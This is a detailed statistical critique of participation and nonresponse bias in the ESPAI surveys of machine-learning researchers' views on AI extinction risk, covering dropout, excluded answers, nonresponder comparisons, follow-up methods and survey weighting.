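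Publicity about AI has not necessarily increased the bias. It may make worried researchers more eager to respond, but it may do the same for those who think the worries are exaggerated. The bias would grow if publicity widened the gap between the two groups' response rates. Researchers may also differ less in their interest in the subject when everyone is discussing it.

The 2023 wave offers a rough precedent. It followed the release of ChatGPT and two widely signed public letters about AI safety, so AI risk was much more prominent than in 2022. If publicity had mainly drawn in worried researchers, the share giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance should have risen, but it fell from 48% to 38%. Real changes of opinion and the addition of four venues could have hidden an effect, though the results show no sign of a surge of worried responders.

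The organisers could test the vague wording by asking on the first page what people expect the survey to cover. If few mention risk, the invitation still hides the topic. If many do, the organisers can compare their answers to the extinction questions with everyone else's. A difference wouldn't prove self-selection, since people who think about AI risk are also more likely to expect questions about it. But if most respondents expected the questions, AI Impacts could no longer cite the vague invitation as a reason to expect little bias.

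## Checking for dropout, skipped questions and excluded answers

People who open a survey can close it at once, leave partway or skip the questions about extinction, and the organisers can remove answers afterwards. In the 2023 wave of ESPAI, these losses were too small to move the median answer of 5%. The losses were much larger in the 2022 wave, and the published figures don't show whether the median would have been the same without them.

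### People who opened the survey and left

Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey, 492 (15%) answered nothing. They are the only nonresponders who could have seen the questions before deciding whether to answer. According to AI Impacts, they could click through at most three pages before the software required an answer, and only the third page mentioned human extinction.

That third page apparently contained the question about long-run outcomes, the only one that people could not skip. Anyone who objected to it had to answer or close the survey. Grace and colleagues report that 100% of those who saw it answered, but that figure may leave out people who closed the survey on that page.

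Half of the respondents got a hint one page earlier, when they were asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved. AI Impacts points out that these scenarios included everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality. But they also included a powerful AI system with badly set goals causing a catastrophe, so a sceptic could have lost patience on the second page too.

About 1,563 of the 2,704 people who answered the question gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability of 5% or more. If all 492 people who closed the survey after a glance would have answered below 5%, including them would lower that share from 58% to 49% and the median to just under 5%. If as few as 35 of them would have answered 5% or more, the median would not change. Many of them were probably just busy, so this group alone is unlikely to have changed the median.

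### People who left partway or skipped questions

The next table compares how many responders completed each of the two most recent published waves. Percentages are shares of the people who answered at least one question.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Answered at least one question | 738 | 2,778 |
| Answered the question on long-run outcomes | 559 (76%) | 2,704 (97%) |
| Answered a version of the extinction question | 311 (42%) | 2,637 (95%) |
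| Finished | 536 (73%) | 2,650 (95%) |

Few people skipped questions in 2023. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, excluding demographic questions, free-text questions and follow-ups that depended on an earlier answer. People most often skipped the question about when the job of AI researcher could be automated, but 90% still answered it.

AI Impacts also concludes from the low dropout that few researchers avoided the survey because they expected questions about extinction. If many had, one would also expect many participants to leave on reaching those questions, and hardly anyone did. This is some evidence, but the payment weakens it. Someone who has already spent ten minutes on a survey and expects $50 at the end has a good reason to put up with a question they dislike, whereas they would have given up only the $50 by deleting the invitation.

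Because the long-run question is compulsory, a researcher who thinks it is meaningless still has to divide 100% among the five outcomes. The quickest neutral answer is 20% for each, which then counts as a 20% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. The public data would show how many people answered this way.

### Random assignment and the 3% objection

To fit more questions into a short survey, AI Impacts shows most of them to only a random 5–50% of respondents. If 40% of all respondents would give extinction at least a 10% chance, about 40% of a random quarter would too, but the margin of error would be about 3.7 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for all 2,637 answers.

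The answers to different versions can also support a single claim. AI Impacts argues that someone who gives at least 5% to extinction within 100 years, or through loss of control, is committed to at least 5% for extinction from AI in general. (Respondents don't always reason this consistently, as the higher answers to the loss-of-control version show.)

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who criticises warnings about AI extinction, objects that only 3% answered the extinction question in 2022. The figure presumably comes from dividing the 149 people who answered the version about future AI advances by the roughly 4,271 people AI Impacts contacted, which gives 3.5%.

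This percentage combines three losses. Most of the people contacted never responded, and about a quarter of those who did left before the end. Both of these losses could cause bias. The third came from the survey's design, because AI Impacts gave the extinction questions to only "a subset of participants", and another 162 people answered the version about losing control of AI. The share of people contacted who finished the survey, 12.5%, is a better measure of participation.

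The 2023 figure would be 7% by her method. If the organisers had given everyone the same version, it would have been 14% with the same number of participants.

Weiss-Blatt is right that 149 is a small number of answers, which gives a margin of error of 8 percentage points for a share near one half. AI Impacts replies that 97% and 95% of respondents answered the two kinds of question about extinction, but those figures are from the 2023 survey, not the wave she criticised.

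Assignment in 2022 was also not entirely random. People who had taken part in the 2016 survey or in Zhang's got the questions they had answered before, so that AI Impacts could track changes in their views. The extinction questions were new in 2022, so these people may have been less likely to get them. That would matter only if their views on extinction differed from those of first-time participants.

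### The worst case for 2023

AI Impacts tests its medians by assuming that everyone whose answer is missing was less concerned than everyone who answered. If m is the missing share of responders, the median for all responders is then at this point in the answers that exist:

percentile = (0.5 − m) / (1 − m)

With 5% missing, the median moves to 0.45 / 0.95, or about the 47th percentile. AI Impacts applies this adjustment to the long-run question. For the extinction questions, it assumes that the least concerned 5% of the people who reached them also skipped them, which brings the total missing to nearly 10% and moves the median to about the 45th percentile. AI Impacts rounds the two figures to 47.5 and 45. In the 2023 data, the answer at both percentiles is still 5%.

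This is harsher than necessary because the 5% of responders without an answer to an extinction question already include those who left early, so there is no second 5% to remove. The actual numbers are 74 people missing from the long-run question and 141 from the extinction questions, which puts the medians at about the 49th and 47th percentiles.

On the long-run question, only 42% of those who answered gave an "extremely bad" outcome less than a 5% chance, so the median would fall below 5% only if more than 13% of responders were missing and all of them were unconcerned. If all the missing responders were unconcerned, the share giving such an outcome at least a 10% chance would fall only from 38% to 37%. If everyone missing from the question about extinction from future AI advances would have said 0%, the mean would fall from 16.2% to about 15.4%.

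The defence works for 2023, but it covers only people who answered at least one question. The much larger group who never responded needs a separate test.

### The same test for 2022

In 2022, 179 of the 738 responders (24%) have no answer to the long-run question. The same formula puts the worst-case median at the 34th percentile of the existing answers. A quarter of those who answered said 0%, so this median would be above zero but might be lower than 5%.

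For the 2022 median to stay at 5%, at least 66% of the people who answered would need to have said 5% or more. AI Impacts reports that 48% said 10% or more, so another 18% would need to have said at least 5% but less than 10%. About 20% gave answers in that range in 2023, so the 2022 share could have reached 18% or fallen just short. The published summary isn't detailed enough to tell which, but the public data is.

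Bias is harder to rule out for the extinction questions. If 27% of the people assigned to them left before answering, the same share as left the survey as a whole, and all of them would have given low answers, the true median would be at the 31st percentile of the recorded answers. If another 5% skipped the question, as in AI Impacts' scenario for 2023, it would be at about the 28th, and roughly 72% of the recorded answers would have to be 5% or higher for the median to stay at or above 5%. AI Impacts' claim that there is "barely any room for bias" from dropout is true of 2023 but not of 2022.

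Dropout also affects the comparison between the waves. In 2022, 48% of those who answered gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance, compared with 38% in 2023. If everyone missing in 2022 would have given a lower chance, the 2022 share would have been 36%, and there would have been no fall. That assumption is extreme. If 30% of the missing people would have said 10% or more, the share would have been about 44%, and dropout would account for a little under half of the fall. Dropout can't explain the whole fall in the mean, which would have been at least 10.6% in 2022 with the missing people included, compared with 9% in 2023.

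There are innocent reasons why so many people dropped out in 2022. Returning participants got a slightly longer survey, and AI Impacts changed the order of the questions before the next wave. Payment may also have mattered. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) explains that the organisers usually offered money for completing the 2022 survey, but experimented before settling on $50 for the final round.

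Earlier answers offer a way to check whether the people who left had different views. At least 711 of the 738 responders started the questions about when AI will reach various milestones, so more than 150 people gave some answers about timelines but none about long-run outcomes. If their timelines resemble everyone else's, fatigue is the more likely reason they left. This would be only indirect evidence, since someone can expect advanced AI soon without expecting it to be dangerous.

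### Answers the organisers removed

Grace and colleagues list what they removed from the 2023 data. The last column is a judgement about whether each rule could have removed some opinions more often than others.

| Reason for removal | Amount | Related to opinion? |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a milestone fell over time | 555 answers from 206 people | Probably not |
| Probabilities added up to 100, from someone who had also made the error above | 117 answers from 67 people | Probably not |
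| Incomplete answer about a milestone | 568 answers from 185 people | Possibly |
| No number for the year or probability | 116 answers | Possibly |
| "I don't understand" a scenario or a trait of future AI | 2–22 answers for each | Possibly |
| "Other" as the preferred speed of AI progress | 29 answers | Probably |
| Extinction probability below 0 or above 100 | 2 answers | Too few to matter |

The 206 people gave answers that can't be right. Someone might say that AI has a 40% chance of being able to do a task within 10 years and a 30% chance within 20. But anything that happens within 10 years has also happened within 20. These people probably misread the question, perhaps by giving the chance for each separate period. (Another part of the same appendix puts their number at 196, a difference too small to matter here.)

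Removing these answers affected only the timeline results. The same people's answers about extinction stayed in, and these may be unreliable if those people had trouble with probabilities there too. Even if all 206 had given an "extremely bad" outcome a probability of 5% or more, dropping them would leave 54% of the remaining answers at 5% or more, and the median would still be 5%.

Some people wrote "never" or "infinity" when asked how many years a milestone would take. In 2023 the organisers recorded these answers as 100 million years rather than deleting them for not being numbers. Deleting them would have removed the strongest sceptics and made the forecasts look earlier.

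They were less careful with the question about the preferred speed of AI progress, where they deleted 29 "other" answers. The options ran from "much slower" to "much faster", so a researcher who wanted AI development to stop altogether might well have chosen "other". Only about 32 people chose "much slower", so the deleted answers could include almost as many who wanted a complete stop.

A smaller problem is that the organisers changed answers such as "<20" to 20 when they cleaned up text. If they did the same with the extinction questions, someone who wrote "<5" was counted as answering 5%, which is the median. The effect is probably tiny, but it can only push the results upwards.

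### The excluded UCL responses

In its defence of ESPAI, AI Impacts says that the UCL team apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys. The team's first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), analyses 4,260 responses, and O'Donovan and colleagues explain that number in their later paper. Of 99,516 people invited, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 completed it. The analysis includes only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form, which excludes 1,058 people, or 20% of those who completed the survey.

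It seems odd that so many people would complete a survey without agreeing to take part. The software may have sent anyone who clicked "no" straight to the end and recorded the survey as complete, in which case most of the 1,058 never saw the questions. They would make up 14% of those who started, close to the 15% who opened ESPAI and answered nothing. Either way, researchers can't use answers without consent, and that rule doesn't depend on what anyone said about AI. Refusing consent could still be related to opinion if the form put off people who dislike the topic.

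The exclusion also explains the 4% response rate that AI Impacts quotes, which counts only the responses that the UCL team analysed. The team reports 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. The 7.6% figure is more comparable to ESPAI's 15%, which includes partial responses, though some people who started the UCL survey may have answered nothing.

The UCL survey lost more people through dropout than through the consent rule. About 2,280 people, or 30% of those who started, didn't complete it. The analysis leaves out all their answers, whereas ESPAI keeps partial responses. In the final dataset, 13% of people left the question about their greatest worry blank. Some may not have been worried about anything, in which case the 3% who named existential risks is, if anything, slightly too high as a share of all respondents.

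## Comparing people who answered with people who did not

Nobody knows what the 15,681 nonresponders to the 2023 wave of ESPAI think about extinction, but all of them have published papers, so the organisers can look up where they work, how often others cite them and roughly how long they have been in research. If nonresponders differ from responders in one of these traits, the survey is biased to the extent that the trait is correlated with opinions.

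### How the comparison works

Looking people up takes time, so organisers usually draw a random sample of nonresponders and, if there are many responders, a sample of those too. For the 2016 wave, Grace and colleagues searched academic websites, LinkedIn and Google Scholar for gender, citations, undergraduate university and the year the doctorate began. Searchers have to guess some entries, so ideally they should not know who responded. The organisers then compare the two groups on each trait, and use the responders' answers to check whether the traits that differ also predict opinions.

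If the responders in each group resemble the rest of that group, the bias from one trait is:

bias = (group's share of responders − group's share of everyone invited) × (group's average answer − everyone else's average answer)

Suppose industry researchers make up 25% of the people invited but only 16% of the responders, and 30% of industry researchers are concerned about AI risk, compared with 40% of everyone else. The survey then overstates concern by 0.9 percentage points (−0.09 × −10). Even a large gap in response rates causes little bias unless the groups also disagree strongly.

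The comparison leaves out people with little information about them online. In 2016 the team could not find an undergraduate region for 12.5% of nonresponders, compared with 8.4% of responders.

### The 2023 comparison

Grace and colleagues looked up 369 responders and 589 nonresponders from the 2023 wave. They report that people who worked in industry were 61% as common among responders as among nonresponders, and women were 66% as common. For citations and region, they instead compared each group's response rate with the overall rate for everyone contacted. People with 1,000 or more citations responded at 69% of the overall rate, and people in Asia at 84%.

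These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the base rate includes the responders. If 20% of nonresponders worked in industry, then 12.2% of responders would, and the share among everyone invited would be 0.15 × 12.2 + 0.85 × 20, or 18.8%. Dividing 12.2 by 18.8 converts the industry figure to 65% of the base rate, and any other starting share gives the same result. In general, if q is the ratio to nonresponders and r is the response rate, the ratio to the base rate is q / (rq + 1 − r).

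| Group | Compared with nonresponders | Compared with the base rate | Implied response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry workers | 61% (published) | 65% | 9.7% |
| Women | 66% (published) | 70% | 10.4% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 65% | 69% (published) | 10.4% |
| People in Asia | 82% | 84% (published) | 12.6% |

So women and highly cited researchers responded at about the same rate, and industry workers at a slightly lower one.

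AI Impacts describes two of these figures differently in its *FAQ*. According to the *FAQ*, women took part at 66% of the base rate, which would make them 62% as common among responders as among nonresponders. The discrepancy with the paper's figure is too small to matter. The *FAQ* also applies the 84% to people who did their undergraduate degree in Asia, whereas the paper says only "people in Asia". Many researchers who studied in Asia now work elsewhere, so these could be quite different groups.

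If the *FAQ*'s figure for Asia is correct, people who had studied there responded at 84% of the base rate. That understates the gap between them and everyone else, because the base rate includes their own responses. They made up 39% of the 1,609 responders in the paper's regional breakdown of forecasts, which implies they were about 46% of everyone invited. On these figures, they responded at 12.6% and everyone else at about 17%, so people who had studied elsewhere were about 1.35 times as likely to respond.

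Grace and colleagues give no margins of error. Women made up about a tenth of each sample, so the 66% probably comes from fewer than 30 women among the responders and about 65 among the nonresponders. With so few women, the 95% interval runs from about 43% to 100%, and chance could almost explain the gap. The industry figure is more certain, with an interval of about 46% to 81% if a quarter of the nonresponders worked in industry.

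### Differences that recur across surveys

The 2016 team compared 406 responders with 399 randomly chosen nonresponders. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) compared all 524 responders to the 2019 survey with a random sample of 446 nonresponders. The table lists the responders' figure first.

| Trait | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Mean of 2,741 vs 4,528 | Mean h-index of 14.4 vs 19.7 | At least 1,000: 65% as common |
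| Career stage | 8.6 vs 11.1 years in the field | 33% vs 20% doctoral students | No figure given |
| Women | 5.4% vs 10.0% | About 9% vs 11% | 66% as common |
| Studied in Asia | 30.5% vs 34.3% | 39% vs 43% | 82% as common |
| Work in industry | Not compared | 35% vs 36% | 61% as common |
| Work in academia | Not compared | 80% vs 68% | No figure given |

(The 2019 figure for women includes anyone not classified as male. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* counts the same 524 responders out of 3,030 people contacted, including participants in the 2016 survey. That is a rate of 17%, so the 19.8% usually given for 2019 may be too high.)

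All three surveys found that responders were less cited than nonresponders, which makes this the best-established difference. Responders also tended to be earlier in their careers, at least in 2016 and 2019. The 2016 paper calls its differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin "small", but responders and nonresponders differed by 2.5 years in their time in the field, and a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries.

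An even smaller survey had a similar result. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda with the same main title as the 2019 survey's paper, reports that 15 of 32 invited forecasting experts responded. All 17 nonresponders had published on the topic, but five of the responders had not. Those five had helped build forecasting platforms, so they were not outsiders to the field, and the paper describes its sample as representative.

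People who studied in Asia responded less often in every survey. The gaps in 2016 and 2019 were each small enough to be due to chance, but a third gap in the same direction makes that explanation less likely. Women responded less often than men in 2016 and probably in 2023, but the difference in 2019 was negligible.

In 2019 responders were as likely as nonresponders to work in industry, but in 2023 they were much less likely to. The difference may arise because a person could count as working in both academia and industry in 2019, which is why the responders' shares add up to 115%. People with no academic job made up 20% of responders and 32% of nonresponders that year, so they were 63% as common among responders as among nonresponders. If the 2023 team counted people with both kinds of job as academics, the two surveys agree almost exactly. *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), another paper from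 the 2019 survey, calls this skew toward academics a common bias in surveys of AI talent. In 2023 industry staff may also have cared less about the $50.

Some of these traits overlap. A doctoral student has few citations and works at a university, so a single cause can make all three traits appear to predict responding. Zhang and colleagues therefore entered all the traits into a single regression, with a correction for testing many traits at once. Only a lower h-index and an academic job still predicted responding. Being a doctoral student no longer did, presumably because the other two accounted for it. Overall, Zhang and colleagues saw no "concerning levels of response bias".

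### Whether these traits predict opinions

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues checked whether traits were related to when people expected high-level machine intelligence and how good or bad they thought it would be. Only gender and region showed a statistically significant association.

Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. They were underrepresented among respondents, so the survey slightly overstates the probability of extremes, but the effect is small because there are few women in the field. Suppose women were 7% of respondents and 10.5% of everyone invited. Even if no woman had given an "extremely bad" outcome a probability of at least 10%, the survey's figure of 38% for all respondents would be only 1.4 points too high.

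Responders who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone else. Their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 10%, compared with 5% for people who had studied in Europe or North America. AI Impacts concludes that respondents to an unbiased survey would expect AI sooner and consider it more dangerous. The direction is right, but the effect on timelines is small. Raising the share who studied in Asia from 39% to 46% would bring the forecast forward by about 0.07 × 11, or 0.8 years.

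Researchers in academia and industry gave similar answers. Both groups gave a median probability of 5% for extinction and 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful, with a median of 12.75% for an "extremely good" outcome, compared with 10% in academia. But "industry" is a broad category, so this comparison can't rule out that staff at the leading AI companies have unusual views.

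For citations and seniority, AI Impacts gives the share of people who put the probability of an "extremely bad" outcome at 5% or more:

| Group | At least 5% |
|---|---|
| All participants | 57.8% |
| 100+ citations | 62.3% |
| 1,000+ citations | 59.0% |
| 10,000+ citations | 56.3% |
| Began doctorate by 2018 | 58.8% |
| Began doctorate by 2013 | 58.5% |
| Began doctorate by 2003 | 54.7% |
| 5+ years in current field | 54.4% |
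| 10+ years in current field | 51.4% |
| 20+ years in current field | 48.0% |

AI Impacts says that seniority had little effect. This holds for citations, which matters most because citations are the best-established difference between people who answered and people who did not. It is less clear for experience. The share of people who answered 5% or higher falls steadily with years in the current field, to 48% among those with 20 years or more, so that group's median must be below 5%. AI Impacts doesn't say how many people are in each group. If fewer than about 100 had 20 years' experience, the difference between experience groups could be due to chance.

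Even a real gap would barely change the overall result. If people with 20 years' experience were 10% of those invited but 6% of responders, the survey's figure of 57.8% would be about 0.4 points too high.

The earlier surveys tested whether respondents' traits predicted their timelines, but not whether they predicted views on catastrophe. In 2016, citations, seniority and gender did not predict when people expected high-level machine intelligence, but region did. The forecast was 30 years for people who had studied in Asia and 74 for those who had studied in North America. Region did not clearly differ between responders and nonresponders, and none of the traits that clearly differed predicted forecasts. Zhang and colleagues found much the same in 2019, although the link with region was weaker and would not have been significant after a correction for multiple tests.

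These samples are too small for "no significant association" to be strong evidence of no association. When Grace and colleagues split the 2023 responders into four groups by citation count to compare their timelines, each group had 53 to 63 people. A share measured in a group of that size has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so a moderate difference would be easy to miss.

### An error in the figures on prior thought

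Respondents' opinions are probably linked more closely to how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines than to any of the public traits. On the extinction questions, those who had thought about these impacts "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about them "a little" or "very little".

For the question on long-run outcomes, Grace and colleagues report a much bigger gap. One of their tables shows that 71% of people who had thought a lot gave an "extremely bad" outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. This can't be right, because that group's median would then be above 10%, and the next table puts it at 5%. The figures also don't fit the overall result, since the two groups would contain about 1,000 people who answered above 10%, leaving at most 30 or so among the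 970 people in between. Until someone checks the public data for the correct figures, the extinction medians are the better evidence that people who have thought more are more worried.

In the same table, 1,113 people had thought "a lot" or "a great deal". They were about 41% of everyone who answered the question on outcomes, roughly four times the 10.3% who chose the top answer alone. Most of the 1,113 can't belong to the small AI safety community, but they may still have found the survey more appealing than other people did.

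The comparison with nonresponders leaves out the trait that matters most, how much a person has thought about AI risk, because nobody can look that up for someone who did not answer.

### Similar careers do not mean similar opinions

The people who respond to a survey can match the invitation list on every public trait and still give badly biased results. Suppose the organisers invite 1,000 academics and 1,000 industry researchers, and 30% of each group are concerned about AI risk. In both groups, 20% of the concerned people respond and 13% of the others do. Each group then produces 151 responders, 60 of them concerned. The responders are half academic and half industrial, like the invitation list, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the bias. But about 40% of the responders are concerned, compared with 30% of the people invited.

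Citations and employer hardly predict what researchers think about extinction from AI, so differences in these traits between responders and nonresponders do little to bias the results. For the same reason, eliminating those differences would provide little evidence about whether the responders' opinions are typical.

Grace and colleagues acknowledged this in 2016, writing that they could rule out a large bias from the traits they had measured, but not from unmeasured ones. In 2023 they wrote more loosely that they found "no evidence suggesting strong participation bias". That is true, but comparing careers would probably not have produced such evidence even if the bias were strong.

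Organisers could compare public traits more closely related to the opinions in question. For example, the two AI safety letters that preceded the 2023 survey have public lists of signatories. Suppose 200 of the 18,459 people with working addresses had signed one. At the overall response rate, about 30 of them would have answered the survey. If 60 did, signatories were about twice as likely to respond as everyone else. Software could do most of the name matching, so organisers could check everyone instead of a sample. People who sign open letters may be more likely to answer surveys in general, so the ratio of the two response rates would not isolate the effect of concern about AI, and most worried researchers don't sign letters at all. Still, a ratio close to 1 would be better evidence against self-selection than any similarity in citation counts.

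### Inviting the same people twice

Some nonresponders' opinions are on record because they answered an earlier survey. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 people who had responded in 2016, and 84 replied. Researchers can compare the 2016 answers of these 84 with those of the other 268 to see whether opinion affected who replied again.

Zhang and colleagues compared only the demographics of the two groups, but their other tables allow a rough comparison of opinions. They scored each person's view of the long-run outcome from −2 (certain to be extremely bad) to 2 (certain to be extremely good). The 68 people who answered that question in both surveys had averaged 0.48 in 2016. The average for all 2016 responders was 0.52, and leaving out the 68 barely changes it. People who came back had been very slightly more pessimistic than people who didn't, but the difference could easily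 be due to chance.

Their timelines had been similar too. The 49 people with usable forecasts in both years had given a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2062, compared with 2058 for the whole 2016 sample. Region may explain part of that difference, since 14% of those who answered again had studied in Asia and 29% of those who did not.

This is the most direct evidence on whether researchers' opinions affect their willingness to answer, and it is mildly reassuring. But with only 68 people, the margin of error on the outcome score allows a correlation between pessimism and responding of anywhere from about −0.08 to 0.13. In the 2023 wave, a correlation of 0.05 would have been enough to shift a 40% share by 6 points. The comparison also excludes people who never answer such surveys, because everyone in it had answered at least once.

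ESPAI's organisers could repeat this on a larger scale if they kept the link between names and answers. Suppose 1,000 of the people who responded in 2023 were invited again in 2024, and 300 of them answered. The organisers could compare what those 300 and the other 700 said about extinction in 2023, and the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

### Pressing nonresponders for an answer

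A survey team can also choose some nonresponders at random and try much harder to reach them. Müller and Bostrom did this with 11 participants in the philosophy conference and 17 of the most-cited authors, writing to each personally and explaining that an answer would help them understand bias. They left out the general-intelligence conferences, which they thought were already biased towards early forecasts, and the Greek association, where they couldn't tell who had responded.

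Three of the 28 people replied, one from the conference and two from the most-cited authors. This was a response rate of 11%, compared with 31% for the original survey. The two most-cited authors gave an average of 2025 for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, 25 years earlier than their group's median. The conference participant's date was later than the conference group's median but earlier than its mean. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that nonresponders expected it later, but noted that the sample was too small for confident judgement. They report only the three people's timelines, so the follow-up provides no evidence about their level of concern.

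The method can work if the follow-up reaches a large part of its sample. Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed it in 1946 for postal surveys, with interviewers visiting some of the people who had not returned the form. ESPAI's organisers could choose 300 nonresponders, offer them several hundred dollars, and ask colleagues to pass on the request. If half answered, and 28% of those gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance, the estimate for everyone invited would be 0.15 × 38 + 0.85 × 28, or 29.5%. The margin of error would be about 6 points, much wider than the main survey's, but the answers would represent 57.5% of the people invited instead of 15%, because each follow-up answer represents many nonresponders.

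A shorter questionnaire would also help. A busy researcher might answer a single emailed question about extinction, though the question would reveal the topic and could attract worried people. Answers might also differ because respondents had not gone through the rest of the survey first. To separate this effect from nonresponse, the organisers could send the same question to people who had not yet received any invitation.

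### Early and late responders

The easiest test uses only people who responded. Someone who answers after four reminders almost didn't answer at all, so late responders may resemble nonresponders more than early responders do. Organisers can compare the answers that arrived before and after the reminders to see whether later responders are more or less concerned about AI.

Grace and colleagues do not compare early and late responders to ESPAI, although the organisers should have the response dates. In 2022 the response rate roughly doubled after reminders, so about as many people answered before the reminders as after them. The 2023 sample could be split in half by response date to compare the share of each half that gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome. A difference of about 4 percentage points would be distinguishable from chance. If the share were 40% in the early half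 and 36% in the late half, one might guess that it was 36% or lower among nonresponders.

That guess assumes that nonresponders are like late responders, only more reluctant. But some late responders were travelling when the first email came, and some nonresponders would refuse no matter how many reminders they got. I-Fen Lin and Nora Cate Schaeffer tested the assumption with court records on child support in *Using Survey Participants to Estimate the Impact of Nonparticipation* (1995), and found that people who were hard to recruit were a poor guide to those who never took part. A clear trend between early and late responders would therefore be a reason to suspect bias, but the lack of a trend would be only weak evidence against it.

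The 2022 wave suits this test better than the larger 2023 wave. Most people had only nine days to answer in 2023, so a "late" responder may have been only a few days slower than an early one, whereas the gap could be several weeks in 2022.

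## Weighting the answers to match the people invited

Once the organisers know which groups are under-represented, they can give more weight to answers from those groups and less to all others. This corrects the mix of groups among respondents but doesn't change their answers, so it removes only the bias that comes from the mix.

### Weighting by group

A responder's weight depends on how well the survey covered their group:

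weight = group's share of the people invited / group's share of the responders

The following example is hypothetical but uses two real figures from the 2023 wave of ESPAI, the 15% response rate and the finding that industry workers were 61% as common among responders as among nonresponders. Suppose 25% of nonresponders worked in industry. Then industry workers made up 15.25% of responders and 0.15 × 15.25 + 0.85 × 25, or about 23.5%, of everyone invited. Suppose also that 35% of industry responders and 41% of other responders are concerned about AI risk.

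| Group | Share of responders | Share of people invited | Weight | Concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 15.25% | 23.5% | 1.54 | 35% |
| Everyone else | 84.75% | 76.5% | 0.90 | 41% |

Without weights, 40.1% of responders are concerned. With weights, the estimate is 0.235 × 35 + 0.765 × 41, or 39.6%. Weighting counts each industry worker 1.7 times as much as anyone else, but changes the result by only half a percentage point.

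The correction from weighting on a single trait equals the bias from that trait, so it is small unless the trait predicts opinion. Here it is 8.3% of the 6-point difference between industry workers and other respondents, or about 0.5 points. The two groups would have to differ by about 60 points for weighting to move the result by 5 points.

Medians can be weighted too. The weighted median is the answer at which the weights, added up from the lowest answer, reach half of their total. In 2023, the median answer for extinction was 5% among both academics and industry researchers. At least half of each group therefore answered 5% or more, and so did at least half of any weighted mix of the two, so weighting one group against the other can't bring the median below 5%.

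### Weighting on several traits

Weighting on more traits by dividing people into finer groups, such as women in industry who studied in Asia, quickly leaves too few responders in each group. Two kinds of employer, four regions, three career stages and two genders make 48 groups, and the organisers would need to know each group's share of the invitation list. Some groups would have no responders, so there would be no answers to weight.

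Raking avoids the problem by using only the total for each trait. The organisers adjust the weights until the employer totals match the invitation list, then adjust them again to match the region totals. The second adjustment slightly changes the employer totals, so they repeat both steps until the totals stop changing.

Here is one round for 1,000 imaginary responders. The targets are 235 people in industry and 460 who studied in Asia.

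| Group | Responders | After matching employer | After matching region | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, studied in Asia | 70 | 110 | 127 | 1.78 |
| Industry, studied elsewhere | 80 | 125 | 112 | 1.38 |
| Not industry, studied in Asia | 320 | 288 | 333 | 1.05 |
| Not industry, studied elsewhere | 530 | 477 | 428 | 0.81 |

After this round the industry groups add up to 239 instead of 235. One more round brings both totals to within a fraction of a person of their targets, and the last column gives the resulting weights. Raking doesn't guarantee that the combinations are right. If industry workers who studied in Asia were especially unlikely to respond, that group could stay under-represented even though the totals match.

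A third method estimates each person's response propensity, usually with a logistic regression that uses all the traits at once to predict who responded. Each responder's weight is one divided by their estimated propensity. If employer is the only trait, the result is the same as in the first example. In that example, 9.7% of industry workers and 16.6% of the others responded, so each industry responder stands for about 10 invited people and each of the others for about 6, again a ratio of 1.7.

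Group weights and raking need only shares or totals for the invitation list, whereas a propensity model needs the traits of individual responders and nonresponders. ESPAI's organisers have these traits for the 369 responders and 589 nonresponders they looked up in 2023. They sampled 13% of the responders but only 4% of the nonresponders, so a model that didn't correct for this would put the average response rate at 39%. To weight everyone's answers, they would also need the same traits for the other 2,409 responders.

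### The assumption behind the weights

All three methods assume that responders and nonresponders with the same traits think alike. Statisticians call this "missing at random", which is a confusing name because the assumption still allows industry workers to respond less often than academics. The assumption fails only if, among people with the same traits, those with certain opinions respond more often.

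Suppose the organisers invite 1,000 people, and 30% of the industry workers and 30% of the others are concerned about AI risk. In each group, concerned people are twice as likely to respond as unconcerned people.

| Group | Invited | Concerned people who respond | Unconcerned people who respond | Concerned share of responders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 250 | 12 of 75 | 14 of 175 | 46% |
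| Everyone else | 750 | 54 of 225 | 63 of 525 | 46% |

Industry workers are 25% of the people invited but 18% of the responders, so they get a weight of 1.38 and everyone else gets 0.92. The weighted sample then has the same share of industry workers as the invitation list, but the estimate is still 46% when the true figure is 30%. Weighting also failed to remove the bias in the two large vaccination surveys of 2021.

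Weighting can make an estimate worse if it corrects only one of two biases that were offsetting each other. In 2023, people who studied in Asia gave higher probabilities of extinction and responded less often, so weighting by region would probably raise ESPAI's figures. If concerned researchers were also more likely to respond, the unweighted figures might already be too high, and weighting only by region would make them less accurate.

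### The cost in precision

Unequal weights make an estimate noisier, because a few people count for a lot. A standard approximation, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, gives the number of equally weighted responses that would be as precise:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

(Meng's effective sample size measures the damage from self-selection. Kish's measures only the loss of precision from unequal weights.)

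In the industry example, weighting reduces the effective sample size from 2,778 to 2,638 and raises the margin of error for a 40% share from 1.82 to 1.87 percentage points. In the raking example, it reduces the effective sample size by about 7%. These losses are small, but they grow quickly if some weights are extreme. If 28 of the 2,778 responders had a weight of 10 and the rest each had a weight of 0.91, the effective sample size would be about 1,520.

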